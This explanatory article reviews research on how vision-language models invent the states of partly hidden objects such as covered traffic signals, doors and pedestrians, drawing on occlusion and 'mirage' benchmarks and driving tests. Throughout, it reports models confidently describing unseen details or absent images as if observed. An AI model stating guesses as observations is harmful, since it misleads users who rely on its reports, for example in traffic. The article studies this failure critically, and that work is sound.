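# How vision-language models invent the state of partly hidden signals, doors and pedestrians

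## What an occlusion trap is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In photographs of streets and rooms, nearer objects usually hide parts of farther ones. This is called occlusion, and the nearer object is the occluder. An occlusion trap is a scene in which the occluder hides the part that would answer a question, while the rest of the scene suggests the usual answer. A VLM may then give that answer as if the image showed it.

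Suppose a car with a camera is approaching a junction. A bus in the next lane hides the three lamps of a traffic light, but the pole and the upper rim of the housing are visible above the roof, so there is clearly a signal there. A passenger asks the model what colour the light is, and it answers, "The light is green."

An object's state is the changeable fact about it that matters for safety, such as whether a signal is red or green, a door is open or shut, or a pedestrian at the kerb is standing still or stepping out. The state-bearing part is the part of the object that shows its state, such as the lit lamp or the free edge of the door. In the bus case, the object is in view but its state-bearing part is hidden.

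The model could have made a correct observation, such as "A bus covers the lamps of the signal." It could have made an inference and labelled it as one, such as "The lamps are out of view, but the cars beside us are driving through, so the light is probably green." This inference rests on indirect evidence, meaning visible facts that bear on the hidden state. The model could also have abstained by saying "The image does not show which lamp is lit." It instead gave a confabulation, a confident statement of something as seen when the image does not show it.

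The confabulated reply may well be true, since signals spend much of their time on green. It is still a confabulation because, with the lamps covered and the rest of the picture unchanged, a red light would have given the model the same pixels and so the same grounds for answering "green".

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), a test built on simulated physics videos, uses "confabulation" in nearly this sense, for a confident answer that the visual evidence does not support. Its scoring divides replies to unanswerable videos into abstentions and everything else, and its judges look for nuanced expressions of doubt, so a carefully hedged inference could count as an abstention. On a road, it seems worth distinguishing hedged inferences from abstentions. "Probably green, because the cars beside us are moving" gives the listener a reason they can check, and it may be a bad one, since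 those cars could be in a lane with its own signal. *Bridging Perception and Language* (Watahiki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable pattern for labelling inferences. Its correct descriptions of hidden things typically begin with a statement that the thing "is not visible in the photo" and continue with "seems" or "appears".

Whether occlusion creates a trap depends on the question as well as the picture. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed furniture in front of objects in computer-generated rooms. When less than 5% of an object remained in view, they counted the question of whether it was visible as answerable, but the correct response to questions about its position or size was "Cannot determine". For partly covered objects, they kept only the questions that human reviewers could reliably answer from the visible part. If a bus covers a traffic signal's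 pole but not its lamps, the signal's state is still visible, and a model that declined to name the colour would commit a false abstention.

"Occlusion trap" is a descriptive label and does not appear to be an established term in the research literature. The closest published material is probably a set of 202 video pairs in which Pramono and colleagues covered the deciding part of a physical event with an opaque occluder. No study seems to have measured exactly this error on real streets, so the evidence comes from related tests that hide different things and use different questions.

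### How a vision-language model produces an answer

VLMs with published designs commonly have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch and some of its surroundings. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, which gives 4,096 vectors. It then averages neighbouring vectors to produce the 256 visual tokens that the language model receives. Each token represents a square 56 pixels wide, which can contain both a distant traffic light and the edge of a bus roof.

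The connecting network converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the converted tokens join the question in the language model's input, and the model treats them like any other tokens. The newer Qwen3-VL also feeds visual features from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the language model, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3.5 still inserts its visual tokens into the stream of language tokens, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes.

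From there on the model writes. At each step it computes a probability

p(w | v, q, y)

for every token w in its vocabulary, where v stands for the visual tokens, q for the question and y for the words it has written so far. It takes the likeliest token, or draws one from among the likely ones, adds it to y and repeats. After "The light is", the words "green", "red" and "hidden" are all candidates. A lit green lamp in the image raises the probability of "green". So may a street, a housing and moving cars with no lamp in view, if training has linked scenes of that kind with green lights. What a model has learned to expect in a kind of scene before it looks at the evidence in this image is its scene prior.

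The model assigns "green" a single probability that combines evidence from the lamp with the prior, so the printed word doesn't show how much each contributed. Hedges such as "probably" and "seems" are tokens too, so they appear when they are likely continuations, not necessarily when evidence is missing.

Training data can blur this distinction further. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team had an earlier model rewrite the captions of web images into fuller descriptions, using the text that had accompanied each image. That text can contain facts that the image doesn't show. A caption that presents such a fact as part of the picture teaches the next model to do the same, though how often this happens is a separate question.

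Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested the extreme case by asking models questions about images they never supplied. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, across 20 categories of question. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The invented details included specific licence plates, and the researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote when given a real image. The percentages do not apply to the bus case, because a missing image is a much larger gap than a covered lamp. But there too, a reader cannot tell from the wording whether the model saw what it describes.

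*Mirage Probes* (2026) treats this as a measurement problem. When an image is present, the output alone does not reveal whether the answer came from it, so the method uses a comparison of the replies with and without the image as a proxy. However, Pramono and colleagues could often tell from the network's internal activity whether a video contained the evidence for an answer, even when the model answered regardless.

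### Completing a shape and completing a state

People constantly fill in the hidden parts of objects, which psychologists call amodal completion. Nanay (2018), in *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception*, gives the example of a cat behind a picket fence, where the viewer's perceptual system represents the strips of cat that the pickets cover. People do this from infancy, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the Visible*. It is hard to do without, because natural scenes contain far more partly hidden objects than fully visible ones, as the review *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* points out. In principle, infinitely many completions fit what the eye receives, but the brain settles on one in a split second, guided by local cues. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* mentions T-junctions, the points where one contour runs into another and stops,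 and the angle at which two visible contours would meet behind the occluder.

In current usage, "amodal" means that the completed region has no brightness, colour or texture. Van Lier and Ekroll (2020), in *A Conceptual Playground Between Perception and Cognition*, say that people do not actually see the hidden parts, and Gerbino (2020), in *Amodal Completion Revisited*, also warns against equating amodal completion with perceiving them. Scherzer and Faul (2019), in *From Michotte Until Today*, trace the idea to the psychologist Albert Michotte and his collaborators, who reported in 1964 that the hidden shape of a figure can be "perfectly precise" while the continuity of its colour is less compelling. Scherzer and Faul give the example of a partly covered face. A viewer may supply the missing eye and skin tone, but on their account the viewer imagines these from knowledge, and amodal completion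 contributes only the continuing surface.

Completion can supply the rest of the traffic light's housing behind the bus, but it cannot supply a lit lamp, because that requires brightness and colour, which completion leaves out. A person who "sees" green there has drawn on something other than the visible contours. The human case helps sort hidden facts into those that the visible part determines and those that it leaves open, but it does not show that VLMs complete objects as people do.

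The test by Watahiki and colleagues includes an example, a drawing of a die. The correct description calls the object a cube, while a wrong one adds that a six appears on the face opposite the one. The six is there on a standard die, but the drawing doesn't show it, so anyone who adds it is relying on a convention about dice. In the Japanese version of the test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right description 89% and 93% of the time, against 94% for people, and both did somewhat worse on questions about hidden colour (86% and 83%). Both models date from 2024, and choosing between two ready-made sentences is easier than writing one that sticks to what the image shows. With blank images in place of the real ones, the models still scored 77% and 91%, so Claude evidently needed the pictures very little.

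Filling in the hidden half of a car is safer than filling in the hidden lamp. Cars are rigid and come in standard forms, so a visible front half usually leaves only one or two likely rear halves. A signal changes between red and green many times an hour, while the visible rim of its housing looks the same throughout. Mistakes about the car also usually matter less, because the curve of a rear bumper seldom changes what a driver should do.

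Guessing the shape of a hidden object is safer, but it can still go wrong. Yun and Yang (2026), in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, had GPT-4o guide an image generator in redrawing covered objects, then compared the completed outlines with the true ones. On one standard set of photographs, the area shared by the two outlines was about 92% of the total area they covered for lightly covered objects and 75% for heavily covered ones. On another set, it fell from 84% to 52%. Mistakes about shape can be dangerous, for example when a driver pulls out behind a truck's cab without realising that it is towing a trailer. The guesswork in this system is honest because the instruction openly asks GPT-4o to "speculate" about the covered part, and nobody takes the resulting drawing for a record of the scene.

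Doors and pedestrians fall between the car and the lamp, because their state is partly a matter of shape. A door is rigid, so a clear view of a strip near the hinge can give the angle of the whole door. If a van covers everything but the frame, the angle can't be inferred this way. With a pedestrian behind a parked car, completion adds legs below the visible shoulders but does not establish whether one foot has left the kerb. Yun and Yang found that earlier image-completion methods could fail even on the coarser question of whether a half-hidden person was sitting or standing.

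### Neighbouring errors

Researchers usually discuss false statements by VLMs as hallucinations. Zheng (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, defines hallucination as a discrepancy between the text and the actual visual content or the user's instruction, which produces non-existent objects, attributes and other details. A model that reports a cyclist on an empty, fully visible road fits this definition, because anyone can see that no cyclist is there. In the bus case, no part of the image contradicts "green", so a reviewer who marks only conflicts between text and picture would not flag the statement.

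Many common hallucination tests use yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is present, so they can miss an invented state. In the bus case, the model would probably answer "Is there a traffic light?" correctly, and the invented colour would never come up. A model may also score well on such tests without using much of the image. Sun, Walter and Zhou (2026) removed a substantial fraction of the image tokens from a set of open-source VLMs, and scores on one widely used hallucination benchmark dropped only very slightly.

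Overlooking is the opposite failure, in which the red lamp is in plain view, perhaps small or dim, but the model misses it or calls it green. A sharper picture or a better encoder could help because the image shows the lamp's state, whereas sharpening the same view can't reveal a lamp behind a bus. Some authors group additions and omissions together (Asadi and colleagues count both as hallucination and reserve "mirage" for descriptions of an image that was never there), but the distinction matters for a hidden state because the two errors need different remedies.

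A single reply is often not enough to show why a model produced it. "The light is green" could come from a scene prior, from a misread green panel on the side of the bus, or from a sliver of lamp that the person checking the photograph missed. Distinguishing these causes takes at least a second image, with the bus moved aside or the panel painted over.

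## Whether models notice that something is hidden

A model that treats the visible part of an object as the whole has no basis for marking its answer as uncertain. In the bus case, the model must register that the bus covers the lamps before it can choose between inferring their state and abstaining. Tests that look only at answers measure whether a model reports an occlusion or acts on it, which is what matters to the person asking, regardless of what the network registers internally.

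### Asking directly

The most direct evidence comes from O-Bench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the Visible* in August 2025. They started with photographs of objects in full view and covered the objects themselves, so that they would know exactly what lay behind the occluder. They selected 20,000 objects from a large photo collection, using a depth-estimation program to check that nothing stood in front of them. GPT-4o then suggested something that could plausibly appear in each scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background. The researchers pasted the drawing into the photograph at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o picked the most natural result. Two passes produced 40,000 images, which manual checks cut to 1,365. In some of these, the pasted object doesn't overlap the target, so the correct answer to "Is it partly hidden?" is no.

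The 4,588 questions fall into five tasks. Two have yes-or-no questions, one about whether one named object partly covers another and the other about whether an object is partly covered by anything. The other three are multiple choice, with four options per question. In these, the model has to identify the object's complete appearance, a conclusion that depends on that appearance (such as the number of tyres on a half-hidden truck), or the percentage of the object that is out of view. The overall score is the average accuracy over the five tasks, and random guessing would score 35%.

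Liu and colleagues tested 22 models and three human volunteers, who answered 500 questions each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.2 overall, against 89.6 for the volunteers.

| O-Bench, August 2025 (%) | Occluder named | No occluder named | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.0 | 96.7 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 53.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 72.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
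| InternVL3 78B | 70.7 | 55.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 71.8 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

The middle column, where the question doesn't name the occluder, matters most for occlusion traps, because a passenger who asks about the colour of the light doesn't mention the bus. There, 15 of the 22 models scored below 60%, and seven of them below 50%. Eighteen of the 22 did better when the question named the occluder. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the two tasks have different mixes of questions (the first also includes pairs in the wrong order, with the front object described as the hidden one). Still, the difference is what one would expect if many models can detect an overlap when told which two objects to compare but don't look for one otherwise.

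In tests by Liu and colleagues, extended reasoning raised three models' overall scores by a little over five points each, but two of them stayed close to chance when asked whether an object was partly hidden. On that question, Claude 4 Opus went from 43.5% to 51.4% and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, from 49.5% to 57.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already at 76.6% and moved to 76.9%. Larger size didn't reliably help either, since the 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 did no better overall than the 38-billion one.

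The models' average accuracy at describing the whole object fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of it was hidden to 36.8% when at least two fifths were, with guessing at 25%. This task measured how well models complete an object, but they may well be better at noticing that something is hidden when more of it is covered, because a large occluder is easier to spot than a small one. Even a small occluder can cover a signal's lamp.

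All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published O-Bench results for models released in 2026.

### Denial of occlusion

On the plain question, models tend to err by saying that a covered object is not covered. For most of the open-source models, recall (the share of truly covered objects that a model reports as covered) was below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. Half of the 22 models said that a partly covered bottle in a photograph was not covered. The tendency was milder when models estimated how much was hidden, where 61.1% of the open-source models' errors were underestimates.

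Liu and colleagues call this an "overly conservative bias" because, in their view, models give the "safe" negative reply and tend to miss an occlusion rather than report one that isn't there. This describes the statistics reasonably well, but for a system that reports on traffic, the negative reply is the risky one. A false report of occlusion leads to a second look or an unnecessary "I can't tell", while denying a real occlusion removes the only warning that the system's next statement might be a guess.

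A general habit of answering "no" is probably not the whole explanation. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering*, Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about depth, and most leaned towards "yes". The comparison is loose, though, because the two tests have no models in common.

Models may also have trouble with depth itself. To recognise an occlusion, a model has to work out that one surface lies in front of another. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested this by showing models five similar objects, one of them nearer or farther than the rest, in images that kept only one or two of the usual cues to distance. Overlap was one of the cues tested. The models scored between 47% and 56%, and none did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The average was only 54% with the most useful single cues,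 height in the picture and relative size. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small models from 2025. The researchers dropped a "not sure" option because the models almost always chose it in preliminary runs. A forced choice can therefore make a model look more certain than it would if it could say it was not sure.

### How recent models judge depth

Newer and larger models do much better on ordinary photographs. Dan (*CueClash*, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash which of two marked objects was closer to the camera, and they were right 98.2%, 95.0% and 95.7% of the time, respectively. Most of their mistakes came from a set of 88 photographs, out of 600, in which the farther object was lower in the frame. Such models should usually be able to tell that a bus is closer than the signal behind it.

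Photographs contain many cues that agree, so a model can score well on them by reading the flat picture. To separate this from understanding the 3D scene, Dan rendered scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones and wrote true-or-false statements about them. One kind of statement is that an object would fit through the gap between two others. The shortcut is to compare widths in pixels, which fails when the object is much nearer the camera than the gap. Dan chose the scenes so that the shortcut for each of five relations was right exactly half the time.

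At low reasoning effort, the three models were right on 76–86% of the statements, but their accuracy was 18 to 37 points lower where the shortcut misled them. On the medium-difficulty statements about fitting through gaps, the difference was 32 points for Opus 5.5, 45 for Gemini and 65 for GPT-5.5. High reasoning effort reduced these differences by 15 to 22 points but did not remove them. When Dan supplied the objects' ground coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, accuracy rose to 99–100%, so the models could do the geometry but made mistakes in working out the layout from the picture.

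They also drew overhead maps of the scenes, which mostly had the objects in the right order from front to back but made the distances between them too short. On a scale where 0 is a copy of the flat picture and 1 is the true layout, GPT-5.5's maps of the medium scenes scored −0.01, Gemini's 0.07 and Opus 5.5's 0.60. If this carries over to streets, a model could correctly place a van in front of a crossing and still underestimate how much room there is for a person behind the van.

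The models treated most hidden contacts as gaps. In 30 of the medium scenes, two objects touched but a third hid the place where they met. Opus 5.5 judged these contacts correctly 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 23% and Gemini 33%. When the visible outlines of the touching objects met in the picture, they were correct 63%, 80% and 57% of the time, respectively.

Dan leaves open whether the picture alone settles these cases. If it doesn't, the honest answer is that the contact point is out of view, which the true-or-false format didn't allow. But a model that was merely unsure should have split its answers between "touching" and "apart", and all three mostly answered "apart". In a further run, Dan told the models which borderline cases the test had left out, which implied that objects that looked close together were touching. Opus 5.5 then judged 83% of the hidden contacts correctly. The added sentences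 described the test as a whole, not any particular scene, so the model's answers about the hidden spot seem to have depended heavily on what it had reason to expect there.

### Looking for what might be hidden

A model's actions can also show that it has noticed an occlusion. In *MG-VQA*, Bhat, Uy and colleagues (2026) built simulated tabletops with up to 15 objects in a tight pile and gave eight models control of a robot arm that could grasp and push things. Several of the models had been released since mid-2026, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. One of the four tasks was to say whether a named object was on the table. The object was there half the time, with at most 10% of it visible in the first image.

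Without the arm, the models averaged 42.5% on this task, which is worse than always answering "no". They were right in 77.8% of the cases where the object was absent and 7.3% of those where it was present. The low score on present objects somewhat exaggerates how often the models answered "no", because a "yes" counted only if the model also pointed to the object's location. The first image was designed to leave the answer uncertain, but the models got no credit for saying that it was uncertain. On a related task, counting objects of one kind, the models undercounted far more often than they overcounted.

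The runs with the arm are more informative, because the models could check their answers. Five of the eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, answered the presence question without a single grasp or push at least half the time. The same five typically made one or two moves when asked what lay beneath a named object, so they were able to use the arm. As with O-Bench, naming the occluder changed how the models responded. The two Gemini models typically made two moves on the presence question, and GPT-6 Astra made four. Astra's accuracy on that question rose from 31.3% with the image alone to 80.7% with the arm, while no other model got above 67%.

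Telling the models to search under things helped Kimi K3 more than Opus 4.8. With this instruction, Kimi K3 moved objects in 519 of the 600 episodes across the four tasks, up from 371, and its accuracy on the presence question rose from 53.3% to 64.0%. Opus 4.8 also moved objects more often, but its accuracy rose by only two points. Failing to notice that something might be hidden apparently explains a large part of Kimi's errors and a smaller part of Opus's.

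Bhat and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra design 40 harder questions after studying how the models behaved. Some of these scenes looked tidy but had small things hidden under flat, well-separated packages. Kimi K3 reasoned that "flat boxes/DVD cases cannot hide cubes underneath in any meaningful way", and Gemini 3.8 Flash described packages lying on the table "with no occlusions". The five models tested scored between 17.5% and 27.5%. Astra itself scored 25%, compared with 83% on the main set. The scores on the harder set are rough because it has so few questions.

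These tabletops are more like a pedestrian almost entirely behind a van than a signal whose housing is in plain view. There is also no human score to compare with, and people shown a single image of a pile might answer "no" too readily if they had to choose.

### When the hidden part can be inferred

Abstaining is not always right, even when a model knows that something is hidden. In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can infer what is hidden. They took pictures of objects in regular patterns, such as cups in a grid, covered some of the objects with a black box, and asked for the total number, assuming the pattern continued behind the box. The total can be worked out from the visible objects, so "I can't tell" would be a false abstention. Pothiraj and colleagues contrast this with a random pile of coins, where nobody could reasonably be expected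 to work out how many are under the box. Nor could a model reasonably be expected to work out the state of a covered signal, unless indirect evidence is in view.

The test has 924 photographs and 1,250 simple computer-generated images, each with and without the box. The error measure for a count ŷ when the true number is y is

100 · |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

averaged over the images. Answering 16 when there are 20 bread rolls, as GPT-4o did in one case, gives an error of about 11%. A reply without a usable number counts as 100%.

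The four models date from 2024. On the photographs, their average error was 21.1% without the box and 27.4% with it. GPT-4o was the most accurate, and the box raised its error only from 13.3% to 14.8%, so most of its error came from counting in general. On the computer-generated images, where counting was easier, its error rose from 5.9% to 9.7%. Three students who answered a sample of the questions with the box had errors of 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the generated images.

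Because the prompt mentioned the box, Pothiraj and colleagues measured how models handle an occlusion they have been told about. On a subset of 149 covered photographs, all four models still had a higher error than a specialised program that counts only visible objects, which had an error of 10.3%. The models improved substantially when the researchers gave them the coordinates of the hidden objects as text, which suggests that they had difficulty working out what the pattern implied as well as counting.

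## How learned expectations supply the missing state

When a bus covers a traffic signal's lamps and a model still answers "green", the colour may come from indirect evidence in the rest of the picture or from the model's scene prior.

### The probability of a hidden colour

Let s be the state of the signal and e everything that the image shows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is

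P(s | e) = P(e | s) · P(s) / Σ P(e | s′) · P(s′)

P(s) is the prior, the probability of the state before seeing the image. P(e | s) is the likelihood, the probability that the image would look like this if the signal were in that state. Dividing by the sum over every possible state s′ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that signals like this one are green 55% of the time when a car approaches, red 40% and yellow 5%. The bus hides the lamps, but the camera can see cars crossing the junction from the side street. Such traffic is very unlikely while the hidden signal is green and quite likely while it is red.

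| State | Prior | Likelihood of moving cross traffic | Prior × likelihood | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.0110 | 0.04 |
| Red | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.95 |
| Yellow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.2535, and 0.24 divided by 0.2535 is about 0.95. If a model answered "probably red, because cars are crossing in front of us", that would be a good inference about a lamp that isn't visible.

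If the bus also hides the side street, and nothing else in view depends on the colour, the likelihoods are the same for all three states, so the prior does not change. "Green" is then the best guess, and it is right 55% of the time. When it is wrong, the light is red in eight out of nine cases.

A clear view of an empty side street is weaker evidence than moving cars would be, because side streets are often empty even when their own light is green. With the same numbers, the chance of seeing no moving cross traffic is 0.98 on green, 0.40 on red and 0.95 on yellow, so seeing none raises the probability of green to about 72%.

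The example also shows that a prior that doesn't match how often things actually happen can outweigh good evidence. Moving cross traffic is 30 times as likely when the light is red as when it is green, so it outweighs any prior that favours green by less than 30 to 1. A model that had learned to favour green by more than 30 to 1 would still answer "green" with cars crossing in front of it.

A VLM may not represent a prior and a likelihood separately anywhere in its network. Bayes' rule serves here as a standard for judging the model's answer, and "prior" is shorthand for whatever expectations the model learned in training. Nobody seems to have measured a VLM's prior for the colour of a covered signal.

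### Where the expectations come from

One likely source is the company that objects keep in training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests its effect on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and that some VLMs use as their vision encoder. The measure of company is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

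which is positive when two words share a caption more often than chance would predict. The researchers generated images of many pairs of things and compared CLIP's accuracy with the PMI of each pair in its training captions. The correlation was 0.97, and accuracy differed by 14% between the images with the highest 5% of PMI values and those with the lowest 5%. A common object was harder for the model to recognise in uncommon company.

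Nothing in those images was hidden, however. The result supports the idea that co-occurrence shapes what a model recognises, but the step from "signals often appear with moving cars" to "this covered lamp is green" is conjecture.

Captions are another possible source of these expectations, but they probably don't teach the usual state of things by stating it repeatedly. People tend to leave out what their readers can work out for themselves, a habit that researchers call reporting bias. Few people would caption a photograph of a parked car by saying that its doors are shut. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) uses linguistics and cognitive science to predict which kinds of information people omit, and confirms that public collections of captioned images lack them. VLMs trained on such collections did poorly at the corresponding kinds of reasoning.

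It isn't obvious which way reporting bias pushes a model's expectations about states. *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) says it skews models towards frequent patterns. But a pattern that is frequent in captions can be rare in the street. If captions mention a car door mainly when it is open, a model could come to expect open doors too often, or form no firm expectation. Neither work tests hidden states. AI-written captions, such as those used for Qwen3-VL, may have different gaps.

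The third source, unbalanced answers in the questions that developers use to train driving models, has much more direct evidence behind it.

### Driving questions with black images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) examined DriveLM-nuScenes, a set of questions about images from cameras on a car. In the multiple-choice questions about what the car would do next, the correct answer was "going straight" about 78.6% of the time. "Going ahead" also dominated the answers to questions about how other vehicles and pedestrians were moving.

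Xie and colleagues then tested DriveLM-Agent, a model fine-tuned (given further training) on this data. On the questions about other road users, it scored 95.6% with the images and 90.7% when they set all its visual features to zero. It had evidently learned which answer was usually right. Setting the pixels to zero instead lowered the score to 64.9%, and on the questions about the car's own behaviour, the model fell from 58.8% to 35.9% without visual features. So a model doesn't always score well without visual information, even when some answers are correct much more often than others.

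For a fairer test of other models, the researchers built DriveBench from 200 moments in the same data, chosen so that common answers were less dominant. "Going ahead" was still the correct answer to half of the multiple-choice questions about other road users. They put 1,261 questions to 12 models in 17 settings, one with clean images, 15 with simulated damage such as fog, motion blur or an obstacle on the lens, and one with completely black images. The models, which included GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, date from 2024 or earlier.

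| Accuracy on the movement of other road users (%) | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93.3% on a sample of the questions with clean images. LLaVA-1.5 got exactly half right in both conditions because it answered "going ahead" every time.

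GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 7B did better than that with black images, apparently because the questions contained clues. Each question named a camera and gave the object's coordinates, and objects in a given part of a camera's view are more likely to move one way than another. Xie and colleagues checked this with Qwen2-VL 7B by replacing the coordinates with a red box drawn on the image. Blacking out the image then removed the box too, and the model's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 50.0% because it always answered "going ahead". Its earlier score with black images therefore came from a tendency to give that answer, plus a few points from clues in the text.

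Models differed greatly in the bottom three rows of the table. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL may have scored below 33% because they declined to answer or gave unusable replies, but accuracy alone can't confirm this. The questions about the car's own behaviour are less informative because several models scored near the 25% expected from guessing, even with clean images.

Models also gave plausible answers to open-ended questions. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and GPT-4o's planning score fell only from 75.8 to 73.2 out of 100 when the images were blacked out. Advice such as keeping a safe distance is sensible on almost any street, so it can score well without any sign that the model used the image. But on questions about what would happen next, Qwen2-VL 72B's score dropped from 49.4 to 5.6.

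Some models became more cautious when the question mentioned the damage. For instance, they replied that the camera crash prevented them from determining an object's movement. Naming the occluder in O-Bench had a similar effect.

Replacing an image with a black one is a much cruder test than hiding a signal behind a bus, and almost all of the DriveBench results come from one source of questions. In a small check on another driving dataset, black images lowered the scores of all four models tested, one of them only slightly. Three of the four then had identical scores, as would be expected if they were all giving the same answer to every question.

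Newer driving tests differ on how much models depend on images. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports that six open models reached competitive accuracy while relying heavily on language priors, and that they made confident decisions without any image. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests region-specific driving knowledge, LLaVA-1.6 7B scored about the same with and without images, but the three stronger models scored 11 to 17 points lower without them. Blurring the images lowered those three models' scores by only 1 to 4 points, so they were using the broad layout of the scene and little fine detail. This is worrying for traffic signals, because a model could infer a signal's usual colour from the layout and miss the fine detail of which lamp is lit.

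Whether a model guesses also depends heavily on which answers it is allowed to give. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) removed the images from 2,991 questions that the images would have answered, and allowed "Abstain" as a reply. Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of them. When a multiple-choice question lacks that option, an answer given without the image may therefore reflect the format more than what the model would say if it weren't forced to choose.

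### Answers without any image

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that researchers showed in 2017 that models trained on an early set of visual questions could answer correctly from the wording alone. This finding led to a more balanced version of the set. A model's score on visual questions without the images is now called a blind baseline.

Asadi and colleagues asked 200 open-ended questions without supplying the images, and counted the mirages, replies that described an image anyway. GPT-5 judged each reply, which counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any doubt. Later tests found similar rates under other conditions. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models across ten kinds of question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), models without special training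 gave ungrounded answers to 45–88% of questions that came with a blank or irrelevant image.

The mirages suggest that priors differ between models, even those that have presumably read much of the same text. When Asadi and colleagues asked which celestial object was in a picture, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon and Gemini 3 Pro Mars, each with fitting details.

The expected answer was not always the normal one, either. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked it for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five types of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common replies, but the model named a disease far more often, including heart attacks and skin cancer. Most people's moles are harmless, so these replies can't simply reflect how often such conditions occur. They may reflect which images people write about. If so, a model's prior for a traffic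 signal might lean towards red, since drivers who run red lights feature in many more stories than drivers who pass green ones. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that the state a model expects is always the most frequent one on the road.

When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard tests, four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On one of these tests, a set of 1,730 university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly without the images and 76% with them. Random guessing would give 25%, and the percentage of accuracy kept includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the models knew.

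Test questions can unintentionally give away their answers. In one study, a small text-only model learned from 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the large multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model like this has learned patterns in the test questions, which are of no use on a real road.

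GPT-5.1 also did worse in most categories when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues take this as a hint that the model works differently when it acts as if an image were there. The drop might also be an ordinary effect of changing the prompt, since the added sentences asked the model to guess from its knowledge and explain its reasons.

They suggest that this happens because training rewards the correct next word however the model arrives at it, and relying on prior knowledge is often the easiest way to produce that word. They present this as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require intervening inside the network and changing the training in controlled ways.

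*Mirage Probes* examined internal activations in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model. The study rephrased each question four times and ran every version with and without the image. A reply counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words without the image. It counted as genuine if the model said it was unsure or unable to answer without the image. The study then looked for questions where rephrasing alone had changed the label, which gave pairs of replies about the same image.

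Next they trained probes, small classifiers that try to recover the label from the activations. Linear probes on the network's main pathway were right 57–75% of the time on individual benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the replies was right 45–67% of the time. The activations seem to carry some information beyond the wording, but in some cases the margin was small. For Ovis on one medical benchmark, the probe scored 68% and the word-only classifier 67%.

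Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 71–97%. However, the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image, so these probes may partly be detecting whether it refused.

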